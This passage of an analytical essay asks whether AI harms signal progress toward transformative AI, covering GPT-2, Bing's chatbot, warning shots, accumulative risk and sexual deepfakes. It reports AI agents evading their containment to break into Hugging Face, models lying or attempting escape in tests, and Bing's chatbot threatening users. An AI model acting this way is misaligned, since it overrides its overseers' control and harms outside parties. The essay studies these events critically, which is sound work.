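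### From breaking in to transforming the economy

AI agents' skill at breaking into networks does not by itself amount to economic transformation. Intrusion suits them unusually well because they can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Much other work lacks this kind of feedback, and METR's November results suggest that models are worse at such work.

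Attackers are also much freer to adopt unreliable tools. A spy can use a model that invents, say, a third of its findings, as long as checking them takes less time than doing the work without it. A hospital that did the same would endanger its patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption for reasons such as regulation and the consequences of errors, but these hardly apply to criminals, who don't need anyone's approval and whose mistakes harm other people. AI-run attacks could therefore become common years before AI does much for productivity, or even if it never transforms the economy.

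Defenders of the milestone claim can reasonably reply that the models in the Zero Energy test were doing something close to research. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. This is nearer to Karnofsky's scientist route than anything in the fraud or facial recognition cases. But the evidence comes from a laboratory that could follow the models' work, and the experiments produced results within hours. A chemist or drug developer may wait months for a result and then have to interpret it.

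The cyberattacks of 2026 fell far short of Karnofsky's remaining route, in which a technology such as autonomous weapons is itself the main driver of change. Most of the known attacks gave somebody access to data. The AI-powered hack of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Engadget mentions, took some of the department's online services down for days. That was serious for people who depend on benefits, but its effects were far smaller than those of an industrial revolution.

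## GPT-2, Bing's chatbot and the idea of a warning shot

Two famous episodes in recent AI history did almost no damage. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and no notable misuse followed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and berated users, but it could not carry out the threats. People still cite both episodes as early warnings about AI, which raises the question of what anyone can learn from events that do little harm.

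### GPT-2

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed in. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, an approach it called staged release.

OpenAI also hosted a dinner in San Francisco that year to discuss what the model might mean. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, went as Google's representative to argue that the caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Carlini writes that he was basically correct, since GPT-2 did "exactly zero damage to anyone". But he adds that he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about what later models could do had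 the better argument. He wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

The staged release can't be the main reason GPT-2 did no notable harm, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019 and nothing notable happened then either. But "zero" is Carlini's judgment rather than a count, and some machine-written spam may have gone unnoticed.

GPT-2 was an important step in AI progress, since OpenAI built the models behind ChatGPT by scaling up much the same method. But it caused little visible harm, so anyone who used harms to track progress would have missed it.

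Carlini ranks future harms by how good models would have to be to cause them. In early 2025 he thought large-scale phishing would take models not much better than the existing ones, mass surveillance would take slightly better ones, and mass unemployment would take quite a bit better ones. If harms have thresholds like these, a model below the lowest threshold does no harm even if the field is moving fast.

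### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Users soon published conversations in which it insulted people who corrected it and threatened to report them to the police or kill them. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept adjusting the system, and such replies became rarer.

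About a year and a half later, the pseudonymous writer Gwern used the episode to argue in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was responding to people who find talk of deceptive AI too theoretical, and who often say they will take it seriously after a warning shot, such as a model that tries to deceive someone but does no real harm. Nothing bad happens in a warning shot, or else we would call it a disaster. The same event can therefore always be described as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch, which Gwern says was the attitude of Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing. So a promise to believe in a risk after a warning shot doesn't commit anyone to accepting a particular event as evidence.

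Early failures will also tend to look silly. Gwern compares them to a small child who threatens to kill you, which is funny because nearly all children grow into normal adults. Nobody has a similar assurance about AI systems. People joked about Bing's threats, then turned them into a meme, and then got used to them.

After a steel plant explodes, investigators usually find a string of earlier faults that caused no damage. Staff had reasons to ignore them, and each time nothing happened they became more confident that the danger was exaggerated. Accident investigators call this the normalisation of deviance. Patching a chatbot can hide a problem in the same way. Gwern points to reports that later models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, could produce a persona similar to that of Bing's chatbot, perhaps because the published Bing conversations were in their training data.

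People can avoid the circularity Gwern describes by saying in advance which observation would change their minds, and roughly by how much. The UK's AI Security Institute did something close to this when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over its hardest simulated network. Two models then did. Without such a prediction, people can fit almost any event to what they already believed.

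The Bing episode was decent evidence that a large company could release a chatbot without knowing how it would behave, but poor evidence that transformative AI was near, because writing a threat takes a model no more skill than writing a recipe.

### Evidence and alarm

People use "warning shot" both for harmless events, as Gwern does, and for small disasters that come before a big one. Either way, the event is supposed to show that a catastrophe is possible. Gwern treats the term as equivalent to "fire alarm", a comparison that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made well known in a 2017 essay, but the two differ. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, and that it is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

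An event can therefore provide evidence about the world, prompt people to act, or do both. For example, a jump in a benchmark score can be strong evidence but prompt almost nobody to act, while a frightening story can lead a legislature to act even if experts learn nothing from it.

People who hope for warning shots mostly want them to prompt governments to act. Governments are often reluctant to regulate a hypothetical risk, and an incident lets politicians respond to something that has already happened. Aviation is an encouraging example, because investigators study every crash in detail and fatal accidents have become very rare.

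Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI will go the same way. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause and fix it. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

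They also expect people to misread a warning shot. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Covid-19 drew the world's attention to pandemics, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock tends to help whichever plan is ready. Simply waiting for a warning shot therefore looks like a bad strategy, and there is reason to explain a risk and prepare a response beforehand.

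Yudkowsky and Soares are among the people most worried about advanced AI, but they reject a premise of the milestone claim. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, the harms could stay small until a system is capable enough to defeat every attempt to stop it. They call humanity's response to earlier signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, a "collective shrug".

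### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 drew a noticeable response. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises, with their safeguards reduced to see what they could do. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the exercises.

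Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It did not yet know whose models were responsible for the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world".

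The break-in mainly confirmed earlier test results on capability, as OpenAI noted in July. Details that emerged later concerned how well the company controlled its models. According to the August account, agents had been getting around the restrictions since May, and one internal team noticed some of this that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant, and testing resumed.

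This looks a lot like the normalisation that Gwern described. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that the event felt like a big warning shot from the outside, but that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

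People drew very different conclusions from the same break-in:

- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked Booth's readers what to expect of much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one.
- Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. OpenAI also argued for using such models more in defence.
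- John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times, in *'Primarily a PR story'*, that it belonged to a messaging campaign that began with GPT-2, in which OpenAI calls its technology dangerous to imply that it is powerful and worth investing in.
- Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue" in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them the access, she said, and few people understand how limited such test enclosures are.

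Thickstun's explanation may account for some of OpenAI's tone, but not for the break-in. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, attributed it to an autonomous AI system and reported it to the police before OpenAI said anything publicly. Khlaaf's objection is stronger. The enclosure was never fully sealed, because it was connected to a service for downloading software, and a better one might have prevented the episode.

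In October the journalist Eoin Higgins went further, arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that the agents were not really hacking and that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them properly. Poor restriction was clearly part of the cause, but the agents also used previously unknown software flaws to get into another company's servers, which is hacking by any ordinary definition. A company's failure to contain a capable model is still evidence about both the company and the model.

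### Did it change minds?

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that, within days of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed a bill that would require companies building the most powerful AI to stay able to slow, pause or switch off their systems. OpenAI said it had locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training runs and put more computing power into monitoring. By October, however, Congress had not agreed on any legislation to restrict AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

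Public opinion is harder to read. These are the polls that bear most directly on whether it moved:

| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 59% (Fox News, January 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, published October 2026) |
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2026) | 39% (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | about 62% (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025) | 62% (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026) |

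The first row combines figures from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters worded the question differently, which could easily produce a five-point gap.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the three-point rise in negative views. The rise is within sampling error if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277 people. Both polls also came after the incident, and between the two polls an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk that AI could wipe out humanity.

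The question about losing control is the closest to what happened at Hugging Face, and the answers hardly changed in over a year. Perhaps the incident raised concern that would otherwise have fallen, but there's no sign of that in these figures. The incident may have made people who were already worried pay more attention, or mattered more to officials and AI companies than to voters.

The incident does seem useful for persuasion. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends a story that starts with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moves to the Hugging Face incident, and ends with future catastrophe. It reports that this story worked with men and women of both ideologies.

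This is almost exactly the milestone claim in the form of a speech. Focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to measure public opinion, but even a perfect test could show only that people find the sequence convincing. They might find it convincing because moving from small dangers to large ones sounds like a trend, whether or not the small dangers lead to the large ones.

### What the absence of harm shows

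If a harm is evidence that transformative AI is coming, the absence of that harm must be evidence that it isn't. Otherwise, people who expect transformative AI could grow more confident after every incident and never less confident in years without one. But the two pieces of evidence need not be equally strong.

The absence of harm counts heavily against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made harm likely. GPT-2 shows the difference, because people at the time were arguing about two separate claims. With invented probabilities, and a starting belief of 50% in each claim, the likelihood ratios work out as follows:

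| Claim | Chance of notable harm from GPT-2 if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio of no harm | Belief after no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 is dangerous | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 | 17% |
| Later models of this kind will be dangerous | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.97 | 49% |

So the same lack of harm nearly settles whether GPT-2 was dangerous, but it isn't evidence about whether its successors would be. In 2019, Carlini mistook an answer to the narrower question about GPT-2 for an answer to the broader one about its successors.

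If GPT-2 had caused notable harm, the likelihood ratio for the claim about later models would have been 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5, and belief in it would have risen from 50% to 71%. An unlikely event can be good evidence when it happens, even though its absence is very weak evidence. A defender of the milestone claim can therefore cite a surprising incident without having to lower their confidence much after a year without one. The same argument doesn't work for common harms like voice-cloning scams.

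The calculation also assumes that we would hear about any harm. Suppose only one harm in four became public. The chance of a publicly known harm would then fall from 0.80 to 0.20 if GPT-2 was dangerous, and to about 0.01 if it was safe. Hearing of no harm would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.81, so the probability that the model was dangerous would fall only to 45%, instead of 17%.

Even one in four may be optimistic for incidents inside AI companies. In June 2026 the public did not know that OpenAI's agents were already getting onto the internet without permission. Booth notes that the disclosure laws in California and New York apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even the break-in at Hugging Face.

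The weakness of this kind of evidence would matter a great deal if governments agreed to limit AI development and later had to decide when to relax the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model. One possible condition for raising the cap is a period without AI incidents. Finke thinks incidents would be a sign that the cap shouldn't be raised, but their absence would be only weak evidence that raising it was safe.

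The main reason is that the quiet period would involve only models trained under the cap. If those models are too weak to do much damage, serious incidents will be rare whether or not stronger models would be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. GPT-2's lack of serious incidents was weak evidence about stronger models for the same reason.

Finke still rates the condition as easy to verify and more accurate than a fixed expiry date for the agreement. The rating for ease of verification seems generous given how much goes unreported. The condition would also be open to manipulation, since anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and a company that wanted it raised would have a reason to keep quiet about its incidents.

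## Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

People can worry about present AI harms without treating them as a sign of where AI is heading. Enough small harms might accumulate to ruin a society by themselves. Kasirzadeh (2024) develops this worry into the "accumulative hypothesis" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can never recover.

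Most earlier writing on existential risk from AI was about what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, where one abrupt event does the damage. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It stops people from switching it off and turns the world's resources, including people, into paperclips. In accumulative risk, no single AI system is that dangerous, but many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a major problem.

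### The steps of the argument

Kasirzadeh doesn't number her premises, but the argument needs all of these to be true:

- AI systems cause many moderate harms in different parts of society.
- The harms interact, so damage in one area makes damage in another worse.
- Together they wear down society's resilience faster than people restore it.
- Past some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would absorb sets off a chain of failures.
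- Society never recovers.

Frauds, wrongful arrests and cyberattacks are enough to show that AI causes many moderate harms. To argue that these harms interact, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect each other. She traces how a disturbance in the economy, politics or the military could spread to the others and grow. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

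She can also point to real precedents for small failures that spread. A trading error can set off automated responses across a financial market, and the failure of one power station can bring down others on the same grid. But these are tightly connected technical systems, and a wave of cloned-voice fraud doesn't overload the courts the way one power station's failure overloads the next.

Whether harms wear society down depends on how fast people repair the damage and on whether existing damage makes new harms worse. In this invented example, damage is a score, and each year people repair half of the damage they started the year with. If harms interact, each point of existing damage makes that year's new harm 2% larger:

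*damage next year = damage now + new harm × (1 + 0.02 × damage now) − 0.5 × damage now*

| New harm each year, before any interaction | Damage settles at, if harms don't interact | Damage settles at, if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33 |
| 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 25 | 50 | never settles |

If harms don't interact, doubling them doubles the damage. If they do, going from 10 to 20 makes the damage six times as large, and at 25 the damage grows every year without limit. Repair matters just as much. If people repaired three quarters of the damage each year instead of half, the damage in the bottom row would settle at 100. The premises about interaction and thresholds are therefore consistent with each other, but nobody knows whether the real equivalent of the 2% used here is large, tiny or zero.

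The claim that society never recovers is the weakest part of the argument. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but economies and supply chains also recovered from it, which counts against the idea that a global shock is likely to be permanent.

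### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart mirrors and fridges in people's homes to steal identities, and small private labs use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.

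Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications also begin to fail. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in this story is too severe to illustrate the hypothesis, which is that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration would start with something societies have survived many times, such as a regional blackout or a bank failure, and explain why a weakened society couldn't survive it.

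The AI in the scenario is also very capable. It has replaced nearly 40% of jobs, so it isn't far from transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition, and a reader could easily take the scenario as a story about transformative AI going badly. But Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk doesn't require AI that advanced.

### Harm as a cause and harm as a sign

Under the accumulative hypothesis, present harms are a cause of later catastrophe, while under the milestone claim they are a sign that AI is becoming more capable. The two claims need different evidence, just as doctors need different evidence to show that smoking causes lung cancer than to show that a shadow on an X-ray is a sign of it. When a bank blocks a phone scam, it reduces the danger a little if such scams are helping to wear society down, but it does nothing to slow AI progress if they are only a sign of it.

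A harm can be an important cause of a later catastrophe and still be almost no evidence of progress toward transformative AI. The false accusations from Michigan's benefit fraud system MIDAS surely damaged trust in the state, but the software was so crude that its failures are no evidence of how close transformative AI is. The three-hundredth cloned-voice scam adds almost no information to the first, but its victim can lose just as much. If harms do compound, the later scam also does more damage to society than the first did.

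The accumulative hypothesis could be true even if transformative AI never arrives. Suppose AI stops improving tomorrow, but governments and companies keep deploying what they have. A dozen countries adopt benefit systems as bad as MIDAS. People get so used to fake voices that they hang up on real calls from their bank or doctor. Hospitals come to rely on software that today's AI agents can break into. If this damage compounds, an ordinary recession might eventually trigger a collapse.

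Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to make this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She is responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe several ways humanity might survive AI. One is a technical plateau, where scientists cannot build extremely capable systems. Vredenburgh replies that a plateau would not remove accumulative risk, because it comes from using AI throughout society without suitable safeguards. This seems right, and it is the clearest reason to keep the accumulative hypothesis separate from the milestone claim.

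It could also be false even if transformative AI is close. Suppose a company automates AI research within two years, and AI is soon doing most of the world's science. Meanwhile, banks have learned to verify payments, police have learned to check alibis, and software companies have used AI to fix their security flaws. Transformative AI would then arrive in a society at least as resilient as before. That society might still suffer a decisive catastrophe, but the earlier harms would not have caused it.

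Taken literally, the definition of transformative AI includes AI that brings down civilisation, because that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. The harms would then be steps towards transformative AI, but only in the sense that they add to the damage. They would still not be evidence that AI systems were getting better at anything.

### Polycrisis and gradual disempowerment

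The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales gives a similar account in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He argues that AI could cause a polycrisis, a set of harms that interact and so do much more damage together than they would separately. He breaks this down into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make things much worse, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

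Bales is more specific than Kasirzadeh about how harms would interact. He suggests that some of them reduce a society's general ability to deal with problems, which makes all the others worse. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Rising inequality creates people who want to join the elite and can't, and some of them try to overthrow it. The conflict weakens the state.
- Dealing with harm uses up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of Covid-19, the UK's health system had little capacity left for anything else.
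- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

His endings also differ from a collapse after a trigger. He describes extreme and lasting concentration of power, or a world in which people have handed so many decisions to AI that nobody is in control. He also thinks an AI takeover is more likely to succeed in a society in crisis. Decisive and accumulative risk can therefore be part of the same scenario, because small harms can remove the defences against a large one.

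Bales assumes that AI will rapidly become more capable and match or exceed people at many tasks, so his version depends more on AI progress than Kasirzadeh's definition does. He wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to examine, and he compares his work to NASA listing the ways a mission could fail. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as improving cyber defence. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means we can't use his paper to estimate how likely a polycrisis is.

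In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that might involve no striking incident. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, would have little incentive to represent those citizens. AI could also give states much more influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be global and permanent and might even end in extinction. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

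*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people might remain numerous and well off while permanently losing their say over where civilisation is going. Every step towards this outcome could be a sensible decision to buy software or not to replace someone who retires, so an incident database would have nothing to record. The paper adds that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Losing influence for 20 years and then winning it back would be bad, but not an existential catastrophe.

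Gradual disempowerment needs much more capable AI, because people lose their place in the economy only if AI can do their work better or more cheaply. That ties it closely to transformative AI, but fraud and wrongful arrests play little part in it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, most of the harms that people cite as milestones are not the most important ones to monitor.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for disempowerment on a smaller scale. It distinguishes the situational disempowerment of individual users from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be linked. If people working with AI outcompeted people working alone, but produced work that reflected human values less well, more and more of the economy could drift away from what people want. So far this is a hypothesis, and nobody has observed it happening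 across an economy.

### Whether people repair the damage

These accounts all hold only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. Bales concedes in a footnote that harms can also reduce each other, because a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that automated trading probably played a part, and that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Similarly, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams led to stricter rules for Detroit's police.

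Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, gradual social harms such as growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust matter far more than an AI takeover. But they consider these risks unlikely to be existential. They also think Kasirzadeh relies too much on malicious actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about what ordinary companies do under capitalism.

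They argue only briefly that these harms would stop short of catastrophe. Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality but also the rise of socialism in response. This one precedent shows that societies can push back against a disruptive technology and survive it, but not that they always will.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. He says they include feedback that makes harms worse but none that holds them back, so people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past responses to new technology suggest that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the outcome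 to vary between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to overcome all of these differences.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulative risk zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and she does describe citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account their resistance only leads to more surveillance, so his criticism is mostly right. However, resisting harms doesn't necessarily repair them, and conflict over AI would be a further harm. Jedlička himself thinks that AI could divide societies into people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced, and that conflict between them could be among the worst disruptions.

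Vredenburgh explains why people might not repair the damage in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sturdy until reserves had fallen too low. An accident can prompt reform only if somebody notices it, and when a system absorbs small failures, people may see nothing alarming until it is too late.

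She sees a similar problem with precaution. One more AI system in one more hospital adds almost no risk and may do a lot of good, so a cautious official who considers it on its own will approve it. The same official might object to all the deployments taken together, but nobody decides on them as a group.

People are probably quicker to repair damage when they can see who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point by comparing transport with social media. After a crash, it is fairly easy to show that a vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. By this reasoning, wrongful arrests should provoke reform more reliably than a slow loss of trust, though the loss of trust matters more to Kasirzadeh's argument.

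Gradual disempowerment is even harder to attribute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by a co-author of the disempowerment paper, answers suggestions like this by arguing that people tend to assume some other part of society will solve the problem. For example, they might assume that the state will redistribute income if automation takes away people's economic power. But automation might also weaken the state's incentive to look after its citizens.

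*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, arguing that culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changes a culture, people may never feel that they have lost anything and so never resist. This could be true but is very hard to test, because we should expect people to be contented both if AI has quietly changed their preferences and if nothing is wrong.

### What data would show compounding

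Even with perfect records, adding up harms can't show whether they will lead to a catastrophe. In the invented example, a society with 20 points of new harm a year could end up with 40 or 200 points of damage, depending on whether the harms interact. Researchers would have to measure how much existing damage amplifies new harm and how quickly people repair the damage.

Researchers could measure amplification by testing whether the same AI harm does more damage in places that other AI harms have already hit. For example, they could compare towns that have suffered a lot of cloned-voice fraud with towns that haven't, and see whether residents of the hard-hit towns are more likely to ignore a genuine emergency call. The towns would have to be alike in other ways, because poor places with weak public services suffer more from almost everything, so finding several harms together doesn't show that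 one made another worse.

Recovery time may be easier to measure. If hospitals take longer to recover from each AI-run cyberattack than from the last one of similar size, their resilience is falling. In ecology, slower recovery from small shocks is a known warning sign that a system is near a tipping point. If recovery gets faster, the hospitals are learning, and the accumulative hypothesis looks less likely.

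Vredenburgh recommends a third method, stress testing, which central banks have used since the financial crisis to check whether banks could meet their obligations after a sudden shock. A city could similarly test whether its hospitals and emergency services would cope with a blackout while forged official messages were circulating. Repeating the test every year would show whether the city was becoming more fragile, without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

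No published data seem to show AI harms compounding across a society. The closest work proposes what to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes how to choose measurable indicators of a society's resilience to advanced AI. According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), the framework covers a society's vulnerability and its capacity to cope and adapt, but is an initial prototype designed for countries. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) announces "Silicon Boundaries", thresholds where AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits, in nine areas from mental health to financial markets. Proposing a threshold is useful, but it doesn't establish that a tipping point exists there.

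*Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, uses expert judgement to identify several ways AI could cause cascading failures or erode resilience. One specialist in food and water security warns that farmers who depend too heavily on any one technology become less resilient, because resilience comes from varied crops and techniques. This mechanism is worth investigating, but the warning doesn't measure how resilient farms have become.

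Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the field still lacks ways to tell when disruptions are becoming critical, models of how they combine, and a method for estimating the probability of collapse. She suggests computer simulations as a next step. These could show which assumptions lead to collapse, as the invented example does on a tiny scale, but they would still need real figures for amplification and repair.

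Compounding could also benefit society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how measures that build resilience in one area can strengthen others, for instance when organisations share information during a crisis. AI could help by improving disaster forecasts or rewriting old, insecure software. Much of this benefit is unproven. But anyone testing the accumulative hypothesis would still have to measure these effects, to find out whether damage grows even after people have used AI to repair it.

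## Sexual deepfakes and the case against the milestone framing

Some critics object to treating AI harms as milestones, whatever the evidence shows. They worry about which harms this framing leads people to take seriously, and about who benefits from it. Sexual deepfakes are a good test of these objections because they can devastate victims even though much of the technology behind them is cheap, widely available and several years old.

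### Nudify tools

In December 2017 journalists reported that Reddit users were swapping the faces of famous women onto pornographic performers. By 2019 an app called DeepNude, which turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude, had more than 95,000 active users. It didn't work on photos of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces this history up to the Grok scandal, eight years after the Reddit reports, and concludes that the technology had changed a great deal but "the gendered patterns of abuse have remained the same".

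Early face-swapping programs took skill to use. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for public download in 2022, made deepfakes much easier to create because people can adapt it on a home computer to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 of these adapted models on two websites, and 96% of them targeted women.

People still make much of this material with open models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual deepfakes and others make them. They identified 24,105 fake images and videos, including 780 made by one person. Versions of Stable Diffusion produced over 42% of the images, and Wan, a free video model, produced about two thirds of the videos.

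Cui and colleagues also found that 55.8% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They see this as a shift towards targeting ordinary people, often ones the user knows. Some of the difference must come from the choice of website, because the earlier research looked at MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule. The finding shows that many victims are now private individuals, but not how quickly that changed.

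People who don't want to run a model themselves can upload a photo to a "nudify" app. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, though the report doesn't show how many used them for that purpose. Both companies removed dozens of the apps. In November, International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors or language tutors to get past app store checks.

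Like cloned voices, nudify tools are very weak evidence about how close transformative AI is, because they would exist either way.

### Grok

The Grok scandal involved a large AI company and far more images. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

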